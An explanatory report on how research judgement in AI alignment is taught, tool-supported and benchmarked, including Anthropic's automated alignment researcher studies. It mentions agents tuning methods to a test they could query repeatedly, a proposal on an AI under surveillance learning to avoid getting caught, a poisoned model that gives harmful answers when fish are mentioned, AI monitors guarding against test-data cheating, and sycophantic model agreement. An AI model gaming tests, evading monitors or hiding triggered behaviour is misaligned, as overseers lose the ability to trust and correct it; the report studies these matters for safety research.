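Cognitive task analysis is a more systematic kind of interview. Researchers who study how experts make decisions in real situations developed a simplified version called Applied Cognitive Task Analysis. Used for interpreting a sycophancy experiment, it might go like this:

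1. The expert divides the task into a few steps and says which ones need difficult judgements. Calculating the score may be easy, while deciding whether to believe it is hard.
2. The interviewer asks for real cases in which experience made a difference. The expert might remember a score that rose suspiciously fast because the model had started disagreeing with everybody.
3. The expert works through a realistic new case and explains what they notice, what they would do, and what a beginner would probably get wrong.
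4. The interviewer puts the difficult judgements, warning signs and common mistakes into a table for use in training or in designing a tool.

One participant in the discussion of *What Are You Tracking in Your Head* said that after a similar interview about designing and running events, they could explain the invisible parts of the work. This is a single self-report, and it doesn't show whether anyone who heard the explanation got better at running events.

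Alignment researchers don't agree on how to choose a project, so interviewing them would probably be more useful for teaching people to spot a faulty experiment than to choose a problem to spend a year on.

An interview can't recover what the expert never knew. American weapons engineers tried to recreate Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, decades after production had stopped. They had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on it, but the job still took years and cost millions of dollars. The original process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew about. A successful alignment researcher may similarly credit their success to a clever method when it really came from a colleague who kept rejecting bad ideas.

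### From a habit to a tool

Medicine has made one habit of this kind fully explicit, so medical staff don't have to discover it by watching a great surgeon. They learn to think of every object as either sterile or not, and to reclassify a sterile object as soon as it touches something that isn't.

Wentworth would start building research tools in a similar way, by finding out what strong researchers track and displaying it outside their heads. This would free their memory for other things and make it easier for colleagues to follow their thinking. In an invented example, a researcher is trying to define deception for a lie detector:

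1. An interviewer records the researcher revising the definition, plays the recording back, and asks what they were tracking at each pause. The researcher was testing every version on a salesman-like model that misleads customers with only true statements. They were also worrying about one constraint, that a detector can't depend on anything experimenters have no way to measure.
2. The interviewer talks to two other strong researchers. They use different examples, but each also keeps a test case and a constraint in mind.
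3. A programmer builds a panel that sits beside the document and lists the constraints and test cases. When the definition changes, a language model works out which cases the new version covers.
4. The researcher replaces "states something it knows to be false" with "leaves the user with a belief it knows to be false". The panel shows that the salesman now counts as deceptive, but so does an honest assistant that corrects a stubborn user and fails to persuade them.
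5. The researcher adds that the model must intend the user to hold the false belief. The honest assistant no longer counts as deceptive, but the panel highlights the constraint about measurement, because nobody can directly measure a model's intentions. The researcher now knows that this is the problem to work on.

The panel keeps the researcher from forgetting one case while fixing another, and shows colleagues why the wording changed. But the language model might misjudge a case, or the researcher might stop inventing new cases because the list looks complete. Without an expert's list, a beginner wouldn't know which cases or constraints to put in the panel.

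The gain would probably be modest. In the 32-day project described earlier, a panel that saved a fifth of the 30 days spent deciding would shorten the project to 26 days, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. To test whether the panel helped, the researcher could write some definitions with it and some without it, and a colleague who didn't know which were which could look for counterexamples.

### Who should build the tools

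Wentworth's main advice to people who want to build tools for alignment research is to do the research themselves first, at least until they have made some progress, so they know from experience what progress requires. He thought most people planning such tools had almost no experience with the hard problems, and that many had turned to tools to avoid those problems.

He compared them to a start-up making products for laboratory biologists. If none of the founders had done much laboratory work, he guessed that their chance of making something really useful would fall by about a factor of ten if they studied their users carefully, and by a factor of a hundred or a thousand if they didn't. An experienced co-founder could solve the problem, but an occasional adviser probably couldn't.

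Wentworth illustrated the danger with a hypothetical tool, a language model trained to suggest precise definitions. He imagined looking at the training examples and finding that whoever chose them didn't know what a good definition looked like. User studies probably wouldn't catch this, because most users can't explain what makes a definition good either. One commenter agreed that the examples would need careful selection, but thought that someone with a good understanding of the philosophy of mathematics might be able to choose them without alignment experience.

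Another commenter thought a factor of ten was too much, and guessed that inexperience makes success 30 to 80% less likely. The commenter argued that products that have helped many researchers, such as Google Scholar and statistical software, serve so many fields that their makers can't have been experts in all of them, but admitted that this was poor evidence, since general products are the easiest to think of. None of those products made research close to five times faster, so they are weak evidence about the kind of tool Wentworth had in mind.

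The difference matters when deciding which teams to fund. If an experienced team has a 20% chance of building a valuable tool, Wentworth's estimate implies that an inexperienced team has a 2% chance, and that ten such teams have about an 18% chance of at least one success. The commenter's estimate implies a 4 to 14% chance for each inexperienced team, and a 34 to 78% chance that at least one of ten succeeds. These calculations assume that the teams succeed or fail independently, which makes the ten-team figures too high if they all misunderstand the same problem. If experienced people are scarce and programmers are plentiful, funding many inexperienced teams could still make sense on the commenter's figures.

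A commenter who was already building tools for alignment researchers mostly agreed with Wentworth. They had taken six months away from tools to learn alignment research and felt that six months wasn't enough. They planned to keep doing both research and tool-building, so that they could base tools on difficulties they had themselves and each tool would have at least one real user.

Wentworth also recommended building the first version for one person or a few named people, and concentrating on making them much more productive. He expected his own ideas for tools to be wrong in many ways, and thought that quick feedback from a few users would correct them faster than planning for everybody. But the resulting tool may suit only those users. A panel of test cases might help Christiano, who spends his time looking for ways a proposal could fail, but be of little use to Perez, who can often settle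 a question by sending a model a few messages.

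## Training and testing research judgement in models

Interviews and research journals help only with skills that somebody manages to describe. Another way to pass on a skill is to train a model on examples of people using it. Language models learned grammar this way, by predicting text, without anyone giving them the rules. They might learn to choose good experiments the same way, given enough examples of good choices.

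### Recording researchers at work

Published papers are the easiest examples to collect, but they mostly leave out the drafts, arguments and abandoned ideas that came before the results. One proposal is for alignment researchers to record these, so that developers can later train models on them.

| Record | What it captures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit histories of documents | Each change of wording, and how the writer responded to comments | Very little, although someone has to back up the histories |
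| Messages and emails | Everyday questions and decisions | No extra work, but some loss of privacy |
| Screens and keystrokes | Everything a researcher does on a computer, including searches and discarded code | Many people would find it intrusive or distracting |
| Meetings | Questions, feedback and attempts to explain an idea fully | Everyone present has to consent |
| Spoken commentary | Reasons for choices at the moment of choosing | The work takes longer |

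A model could learn from a document's edit history by predicting the writer's next change from an unfinished draft. For example, if a reviewer had objected to a definition of deception by citing a salesman who misleads customers with true statements, the model would have to predict how the writer revised the definition. Many alignment researchers already write in online editors that save every change, so models could train on years of old documents.

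Spoken commentary takes more of a researcher's time. Nanda, who once recorded himself working on a small research problem, estimated that narrating ordinary work would make it take 10 to 20% longer. At that rate, someone who narrated four hours of work a week would lose 24 to 48 minutes a week and produce about 200 hours of narrated work in a 50-week year.

Recordings also create more data that could be stolen or leaked, and a public model trained on them might reveal unpublished research. The proposal would therefore let researchers choose whether to take part and when to release their data.

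One argument for training models to imitate researchers is that it gives them less incentive to game their grading than rewarding them for pleasing people does. Their skill would probably level off near that of the researchers they imitate, but developers could run many fast copies. No experiment yet supports this argument. Recordings of researchers' work also capture bad decisions as faithfully as good ones, so a model trained on everybody's recordings would learn to work like an average researcher.

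### Feedback from safety researchers

Researchers could also correct a model as they use it. Demski (2024), in *LLMs for alignment research a safety priority*, compared using Claude for programming with using it for the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment. Both involve turning a loose description into something formal, but Claude was useful only for the programming. On alignment, it agreed with whatever Demski wrote, repeated it back, and usually reasoned badly when it tried to add something.

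Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers. The researchers would use a model for their own work and comment on specific answers, and the engineers would update the model to retain the corrections. For example, a model asked for papers on a narrow topic may invent plausible references. A developer can learn from a thumbs-down only that something was wrong. If a researcher marks which references are real and adds the missing ones, the engineers can use those corrections to update the model. The same method could teach habits, such as when to ask a question before answering.

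Demski wanted the researchers to have a safety project of their own other than making AI useful for safety research. Otherwise, nobody involved would know whether the tool helped with anything else. Wentworth similarly advised tool builders to do the research themselves first. Demski also wanted the tools to be designed to work with people rather than autonomously.

The complaints come from one person's experience, mostly with models older than Claude 3, which was current when Demski wrote. A reader suspected that better prompts would have helped, and Demski admitted to not being much of a prompt engineer. The proposal matters more than the complaints because current models still struggle to judge alignment proposals. But Demski's proposal depends on detailed feedback from a few busy people, and Demski had only an impression that fairly small amounts of text would be enough to change a large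 model's behaviour.

### Learning from journal decisions

Journals have spent decades deciding which papers to publish, which gives academic fields a large record of judgements. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether models could learn from this record. They reduced published articles from eight social sciences to short pitches that kept the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts sorted the journals into four tiers, and a model had to predict from the pitch alone which tier of journal had published the article.

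Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,479 management research pitches, each labelled with the right tier. They tested the models on 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025. They gave the same 120 pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers and 11 leading general-purpose models.

| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
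| General-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Best general-purpose model | 38.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority vote covers only the 89 pitches on which the experts didn't tie. In the other seven fields, where nobody tested human experts, the best fine-tuned model scored from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Training for all eight fields cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on one graphics processor.

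The models learned better from examples alone than from practice at explaining their judgements. When Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning its way to the right tier, it reached only 40.3%. They tried only one such method, but the result fits the idea that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words.

The untuned models' scores probably understate how well they can judge pitches. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. When asked to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 79% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of what the fine-tuned models learned may therefore be where journals draw the lines between tiers.

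General-purpose models also seem to do better when they can read the whole paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) covers finance papers that a conference committee had already selected. Papers that a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The model's judgements of correctness and exposition were the useful ones, and both qualities are hard to assess from a short pitch.

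Gong and colleagues' results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for alignment. Management has an agreed hierarchy of journals and thousands of articles to learn from, whereas much alignment research appears on a forum. Forum votes and conference decisions could serve as labels, but they partly reflect what is popular. Models trained on management articles also did much worse in the other social sciences, where the best averaged 37.9%, so alignment would need its own training data. That data would also go out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. Alignment has probably changed more than management has since 2020.

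A journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's worth. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and established ways of thinking. They suggest using the models to sort submissions and leaving the uncertain ones to people.

### TASTE, a test of judgement about alignment research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of alignment judgement. It measures how often a model prefers the same research proposal as an experienced AI safety researcher.

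Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have led to it, such as why defences that score well in tests fail against new attacks in real use. Baig and colleagues kept 45 questions, drawn from Claude's and some of their own. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of automatic selection, with some human guidance, narrowed these to three. One of the resulting 135 proposals would test whether an AI under surveillance can learn to avoid getting caught by noticing side effects such as delays.

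Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a score of 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. For each question, four of them independently scored the proposals and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, if one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, another agreed 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. Both restrictions were necessary, since strongly confident scores from before the discussion gave 59%, and scores from after it at any level of confidence gave 49%. They compared each researcher with the pair who had not taken part in the same discussion, so the rise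 can't simply be due to discussion partners persuading each other.

Recordings of the discussions suggest why talking helped. In 17% of 129 disagreements, one person had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can fix many of these problems. It is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A model, Fable 5, sorted the disagreements into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

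For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77% of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These figures apply to unusually clear choices, and researchers choosing between two similar projects would agree less often.

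Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 58%. Newer or larger models were often no better than older or smaller ones. For example, the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, higher than Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%.

With so few pairs, the error bars are about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Even the top score could partly be luck, since the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 independent pairs would be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it showed a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time.

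Many of the mistakes arose because the models often ignored their instructions when both proposals answered the same question. The instructions, which researchers also received, were to judge the proposals on their merits and not on how well they answered the question. Fable 5 was right on only 31% of the 18 pairs that shared a question, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

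The 69% score is close to the 76% agreement among researchers on pairs from different questions. It may overstate the model's judgement, because Fable 5's score on those 74 pairs fell to 61% without the question. The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Removing the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and researchers about 70%.

The models also seemed to give novelty too little weight. When asked which proposal was more novel, they gave answers that matched the researchers' overall preferences fairly well. But the models' own overall preferences were almost unrelated to novelty and followed their judgements of importance, which matched the researchers' preferences only weakly. The models may therefore have some of the knowledge they need but not use it well.

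Baig and colleagues came closest to teaching taste from examples when they showed the models examples of researchers' scores and comments, and the results were mixed. With examples added to the instructions, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, the models looked for the habits of particular researchers. One model wrote that a researcher usually gave a 3 and disliked projects with a lot of synthetic data. Knowing this may help to predict the researcher's next score without revealing why a project is good.

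Critics objected that the comparison with people was unfair. The researchers discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, but the models didn't. The researchers agreed more often than chance only after this discussion. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be more precise to compare the models with pairs of researchers who had talked. Another critic worked out that each researcher had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had used little text for reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both have done better with more time and information.

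In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two AI-written proposals from 40 and entered them in the real selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. So a model can write an average proposal with human help in choosing, but two proposals are too few to show how often.

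### Guessing the rest of a paper

A test from July 2026 measured whether models could plan the experiments that follow a first result. It used four alignment papers, keeping the main finding of each and removing the other experiments. Each model then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any matched the removed ones. A proposal counted as a match if it varied the same thing in the same way, even if it predicted the opposite result.

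The share of missing experiments that the models recovered depended heavily on the paper. With 64 proposals each, the models together recovered all 8 missing experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from another and 7 of 9 from a third, but only 2 of 7 from the fourth. Results varied about 1.4 times as much between papers as between models. Fable 5 wasn't clearly better than smaller models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat it on all four papers.

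The hardest paper began with a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The model behaved well in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the seven missing experiments concerned inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training to behave badly so that it won't behave badly without the instruction. No model connected the fish result to inoculation prompting. When the designers revealed one of the inoculation results and tried again, the models sometimes proposed the same experiment with different data, but none found the two least obvious experiments in 35 attempts.

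A low score could show a lack of taste, but it can also mean that the model proposed a different good idea. The models' other proposals were often sensible. For example, Sonnet suggested giving the finished model to testers who knew nothing about its training, to see whether they could discover what triggered the harmful answers. The original researchers might have learned something from that experiment.

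One critic pointed out an error in the check for memorised papers. The designers had asked each model whether it recognised the text, and excluded two models from one paper's results because they answered yes. But one of those models, Haiku 4.5, was released before the paper, so its answer was probably wrong. In a new check, no model could name any of that paper's authors. The critic doubted that any of the papers had been memorised and worried more about the small samples, with only four papers and four runs for each setting. The critic also thought better prompts might improve the models' performance.

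Even a high score wouldn't show that a model can choose between experiments. GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 8.8 of the 12 missing experiments from one paper, but a researcher would have had to find them among 64 proposals.

### Comparing ideas with later research

Other benchmarks use later outcomes instead of expert ratings as the answer. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations. Leading models from late 2025 were bad at predicting the ranking from a summary of each paper's main idea. Citation speed measures popularity as much as importance, however. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) has a similar weakness, because it grades judgements of innovation in six disciplines against an index built from publication data.

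IdeaForecastBench, from *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), covers 52 topics. It gives a model a field's literature up to some date and checks whether later papers match the model's ideas. Qwen2.5, an older open model, beat GPT-4.1, but it made broader forecasts. A broad idea such as "make lie detectors more reliable" is more likely than a precise one to match a later paper, but it is much less useful.

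*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 proposals from newer AI models, in four areas of computer science, with papers published in 2026. The models could read papers published up to the end of 2025. Their proposals resembled the 2026 papers only 18% as closely as those papers resembled one another. The models often took up the same problems as human researchers but seldom the same approaches, and making many more proposals didn't close the gap.

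People writing in 2026 could read each other's new work, which may explain part of the gap. But Zhong and colleagues also had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, so on the whole they weren't good ideas that people had overlooked.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring ideas against a later paper rewards a model for finding the one path that researchers happened to take. Wang and colleagues instead require every proposal to state in advance which result would prove it wrong, and compare the quality of the proposed tests. This is closer to Sherburn's practice of asking whether any result of a project would change his mind, but it still doesn't show which proposals would have worked.

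### Running every proposed experiment

To test a model's research judgement, researchers have to run the experiments it proposes, including the ones it ranks last. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six models this way in October, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would reach a stated threshold and ranked them. Other AI agents then tried to carry out all 415 experiments.

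According to three AI judges and a literature search, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new. The models were therefore quite good at producing worthwhile experiments, but only 73 of the 194 went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models also tended to have the same ideas. On one paper, the four larger models all started with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

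The models were less good at choosing among their proposed experiments. A model's favourite matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written first. Reading the code and searching the literature didn't measurably improve the models' predictions. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals predicted about as well.

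These results cover newer models than TASTE did, but they don't show whether the models are better or worse at alignment. The experiments had to run within 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and AI models judged their value. Those judges may share the blind spots of the models that proposed the experiments. Still, the study tests how well models choose which experiments to run before anyone knows the results, which is the skill a research tool would need.

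### What a high score would mean

A model that always agreed with experts would also repeat their mistakes. A model trained on the field's preferences from just before GPT-3 might have given low scores to proposals for studying language models, which most of the field now studies. Expert agreement is still useful evidence, because many alignment questions have no other evidence, but it is weakest for the unusual ideas that would change the experts' minds.

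How much good judgement speeds up research also depends on how much projects differ in value. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two proposals, one worth twice as much as the other. Picking the better one 77% of the time yields 1.18 times as much value as tossing a coin, and picking it 60% of the time yields 1.07 times as much. If the better proposal is worth ten times as much, the gains rise to 1.44 and 1.16. Choosing from a longer list could help more, but choosing between two proposals at either level of accuracy would not by itself make research several times faster.

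Benchmarks also become less informative once developers use them to improve models. One reader of TASTE worried that it would give Anthropic a target for training research taste in general. A creator of the benchmark replied that companies would probably use it to choose between training methods, and that nobody knows how far better scores would carry over to other kinds of research. The creator argued that models would already be much better at such tasks if improvements carried over easily.

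Baig and colleagues intend TASTE as a held-out benchmark, but its scores can mislead even if the answers stay out of the training data. A developer who tried 20 useless training methods and kept the one with the best score would probably see about 60% on 92 pairs. One researcher labelled 38 of those pairs, so a method could also do well by matching that person's preferences. To check for both problems, the developer could test the chosen method once on new proposals scored by different researchers, and carry out some of the proposals that the model and the researchers disagree about.

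## Automated researchers that test many ideas

In TASTE, the best model picked experienced researchers' preferred proposal only 60% of the time. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) with such poor taste might still make progress by trying a hundred methods and keeping whichever scores best. Anthropic tested this approach in April and August 2026 on problems with a numerical score. In both studies, the agents' best methods scored higher than anything people had produced for comparison.

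### The loop

Chen and colleagues describe the August system in detail. If the task is to make a small model less sycophantic, the system works like this:

1. Four agents search the literature and write a short recipe for each published method they find.
2. An AAR reads the recipes and earlier results, compares a few candidate methods, and writes a short paper about the one it prefers. In one example, the small model answers a question, a user objects, and training makes the model more likely to keep its answer than to give in.
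3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper describes the code accurately.
4. The AAR trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tests the trained model and returns its scores. The AAR never sees the test questions.
6. The AAR posts its method, code and score to a forum and a leaderboard, where other agents can build on them.

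The AAR then starts again in a new session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried. Five AARs work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stop improving. They have to write each paper before they see the result, so they can't make up an explanation afterwards.

### Volume against taste

Suppose a good researcher's ideas work one time in ten, and an agent's ideas work one time in a hundred. If *h* is the share of ideas that work, the chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is:

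chance of success = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

The researcher has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and the agent has a 63% chance in a hundred, so making ten times as many tries almost compensates for taste that is ten times worse.

Testing many ideas only helps if each attempt is cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees per agent and $150 an hour per human researcher. A person who spent eight hours on one idea cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. The comparison would be very different if each attempt required training a large model for a month.

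The scores also have to be trustworthy. If a test wrongly passes one bad idea in 20, the researcher's ten tries produce on average one good idea that passes and about 0.45 bad ones, so about two thirds of the passing ideas are good. The agent's hundred tries also produce one good idea, but about five bad ones pass with it, so only about a sixth of the passing ideas are good.

Finally, the tries have to differ from each other. A hundred tries that test each of ten ideas ten times have only about a 10% chance of success.

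### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study used the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors, which people may face with future systems. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model stands in for the human supervisors and labels training examples, often wrongly. A stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, it learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

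Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and a student with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

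The comparison favours the agents in two ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time, and the people tuned existing methods without trying to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh data.

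To find out how much it overstated this, they tried the two best methods on mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. That method relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

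A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, went less well. The method estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly from the student's own predictions, then trained the student on corrected labels. This raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been noise. Before training, Sonnet 4's predictions about the replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these predictions poorly, because they had the model answer only A or B without reasoning first.

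Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried on a large model. Either way, one failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods. The failure does fit Wen and colleagues' broader finding that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

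### Different starting points and fixed workflows

Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without giving each one its own vague starting point. The agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, but they improved more slowly and finished well below the agents with different starting points. A likely reason, given the arithmetic above, is that nine agents trying the same idea learn little more than one would.

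The agents did much worse when the researchers gave them more detailed guidance, in the form of a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of the ideas were again variations on a few themes, and others sounded sensible but didn't work. The agents kept using computing power on bad ideas from the list that they could have dropped after one discouraging result if left to themselves.

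A fixed workflow caused a similar problem. Wen and colleagues first made the agents propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a short test, train fully and analyse the result, in that order. Agents had to rush into full training even when an idea depended on a doubtful assumption. Without the workflow, they designed a small experiment to check the assumption and trained fully only if it held. Perez gives human researchers similar advice.

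The agents also learned more from failure than a simple search program would. A program that sees only scores may abandon a line of work after one bad result, whereas an agent can read the training records, find that a setting made training unstable, and try again. These lessons about workflows and failures come from notes made during the system's development, and Wen and colleagues did not test them at full scale.

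The April results partly support Anthropic's suggestion that a large volume of ideas can make up for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues go further, arguing that if taste just means picking directions that end up scoring well, researchers may need only variety. However, people chose the problem, built a test that was hard to cheat on, and wrote the starting points, so the agents had to do without taste mostly at the later stage of choosing what to try next.

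### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is one problem with one score, but in August, Chen and colleagues gave AARs ten problems, each with three to five benchmarks. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and proposed 1,601 methods in all, mostly for models with two to four billion parameters.

For each benchmark, the score was again the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares:

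overall score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the shares for the *n* benchmarks. A method that achieves 80%, 80% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If it makes no improvement on one of them, it scores zero. This gives agents a strong reason to improve the model's behaviour on every benchmark instead of exploiting the easiest one.

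The table gives Chen and colleagues' results and, where human researchers proposed ideas, the score of the best one. The scores for human ideas don't account for side effects on the model's other abilities.

| Failure | Agents' best method | Best human idea | Hours until agents passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a measure of the goal) | 96% | 0% | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 68% | 9.7 |
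| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 15% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | None proposed | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | None proposed | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None proposed | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 7.4 |

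The methods also worked beyond the benchmarks that the agents tuned them on. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The held-out benchmark for sycophancy was a new dataset in which users pushed back over several turns. The methods also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They made models safer in almost all of the Petri audits, in which one AI model tests another in invented situations.

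Having several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents worked on prompt injection using only one benchmark, their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method achieved 2% of the possible improvement on one and made the model worse on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three separate teams, each tuning on a different benchmark. Every team raised the score on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods barely changed the scores on benchmarks that their team hadn't used.

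Even with several benchmarks, the method that scores highest doesn't always make the model safest. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for reducing deception by their benchmark scores and tested four of them with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model got 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking got 5.4, and the top method got 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method got 2.5 and the top method 2.1. Much of the agents' later work may therefore have raised the benchmark scores without making the model much safer. Because they tested only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gains had stopped or just become too small to detect.

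Most of the methods were not very original. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a version of a published technique. Many agents improved this technique by adjusting the model's internal activity to get cleaner answers to learn from. The choice of training method mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary training on examples, the best sycophancy score fell from 26% to between 4% and 6%.

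They also tried accepting only methods that another model judged surprising. This matched or raised the benchmark scores for both failures they tested. In Petri audits, though, the new method was much safer for power seeking but less safe for sycophancy.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas in the table came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and spent up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues then turned each idea into code and tested it.

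The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. This average includes reward hacking and social bias, for which every human idea scored zero, and power seeking, for which the only human idea damaged the model's other abilities. On the other four failures, the agents averaged 8.6 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%.

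The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents saw a score after every attempt, while the researchers never saw one and so couldn't fix a method that almost worked. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky.

In a rough calculation that assumes people and agents have equally good ideas, with scores that vary at random, the best of 150 agent methods would still beat the best of four human ideas 97% of the time. With the actual numbers of ideas and methods, the agents would win on all seven failures about three times in four. The agents' result is therefore weak evidence about whether their typical idea is better than a typical researcher's, or whether agents can replace experts. It does show that many quick attempts with feedback can beat a few careful attempts without feedback.

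For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. The human version concentrated on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agents' version used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

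Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they started with a human idea. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one of the researchers' ideas and then improve it, though they could switch to something else after giving it a fair try. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in another 30 runs.

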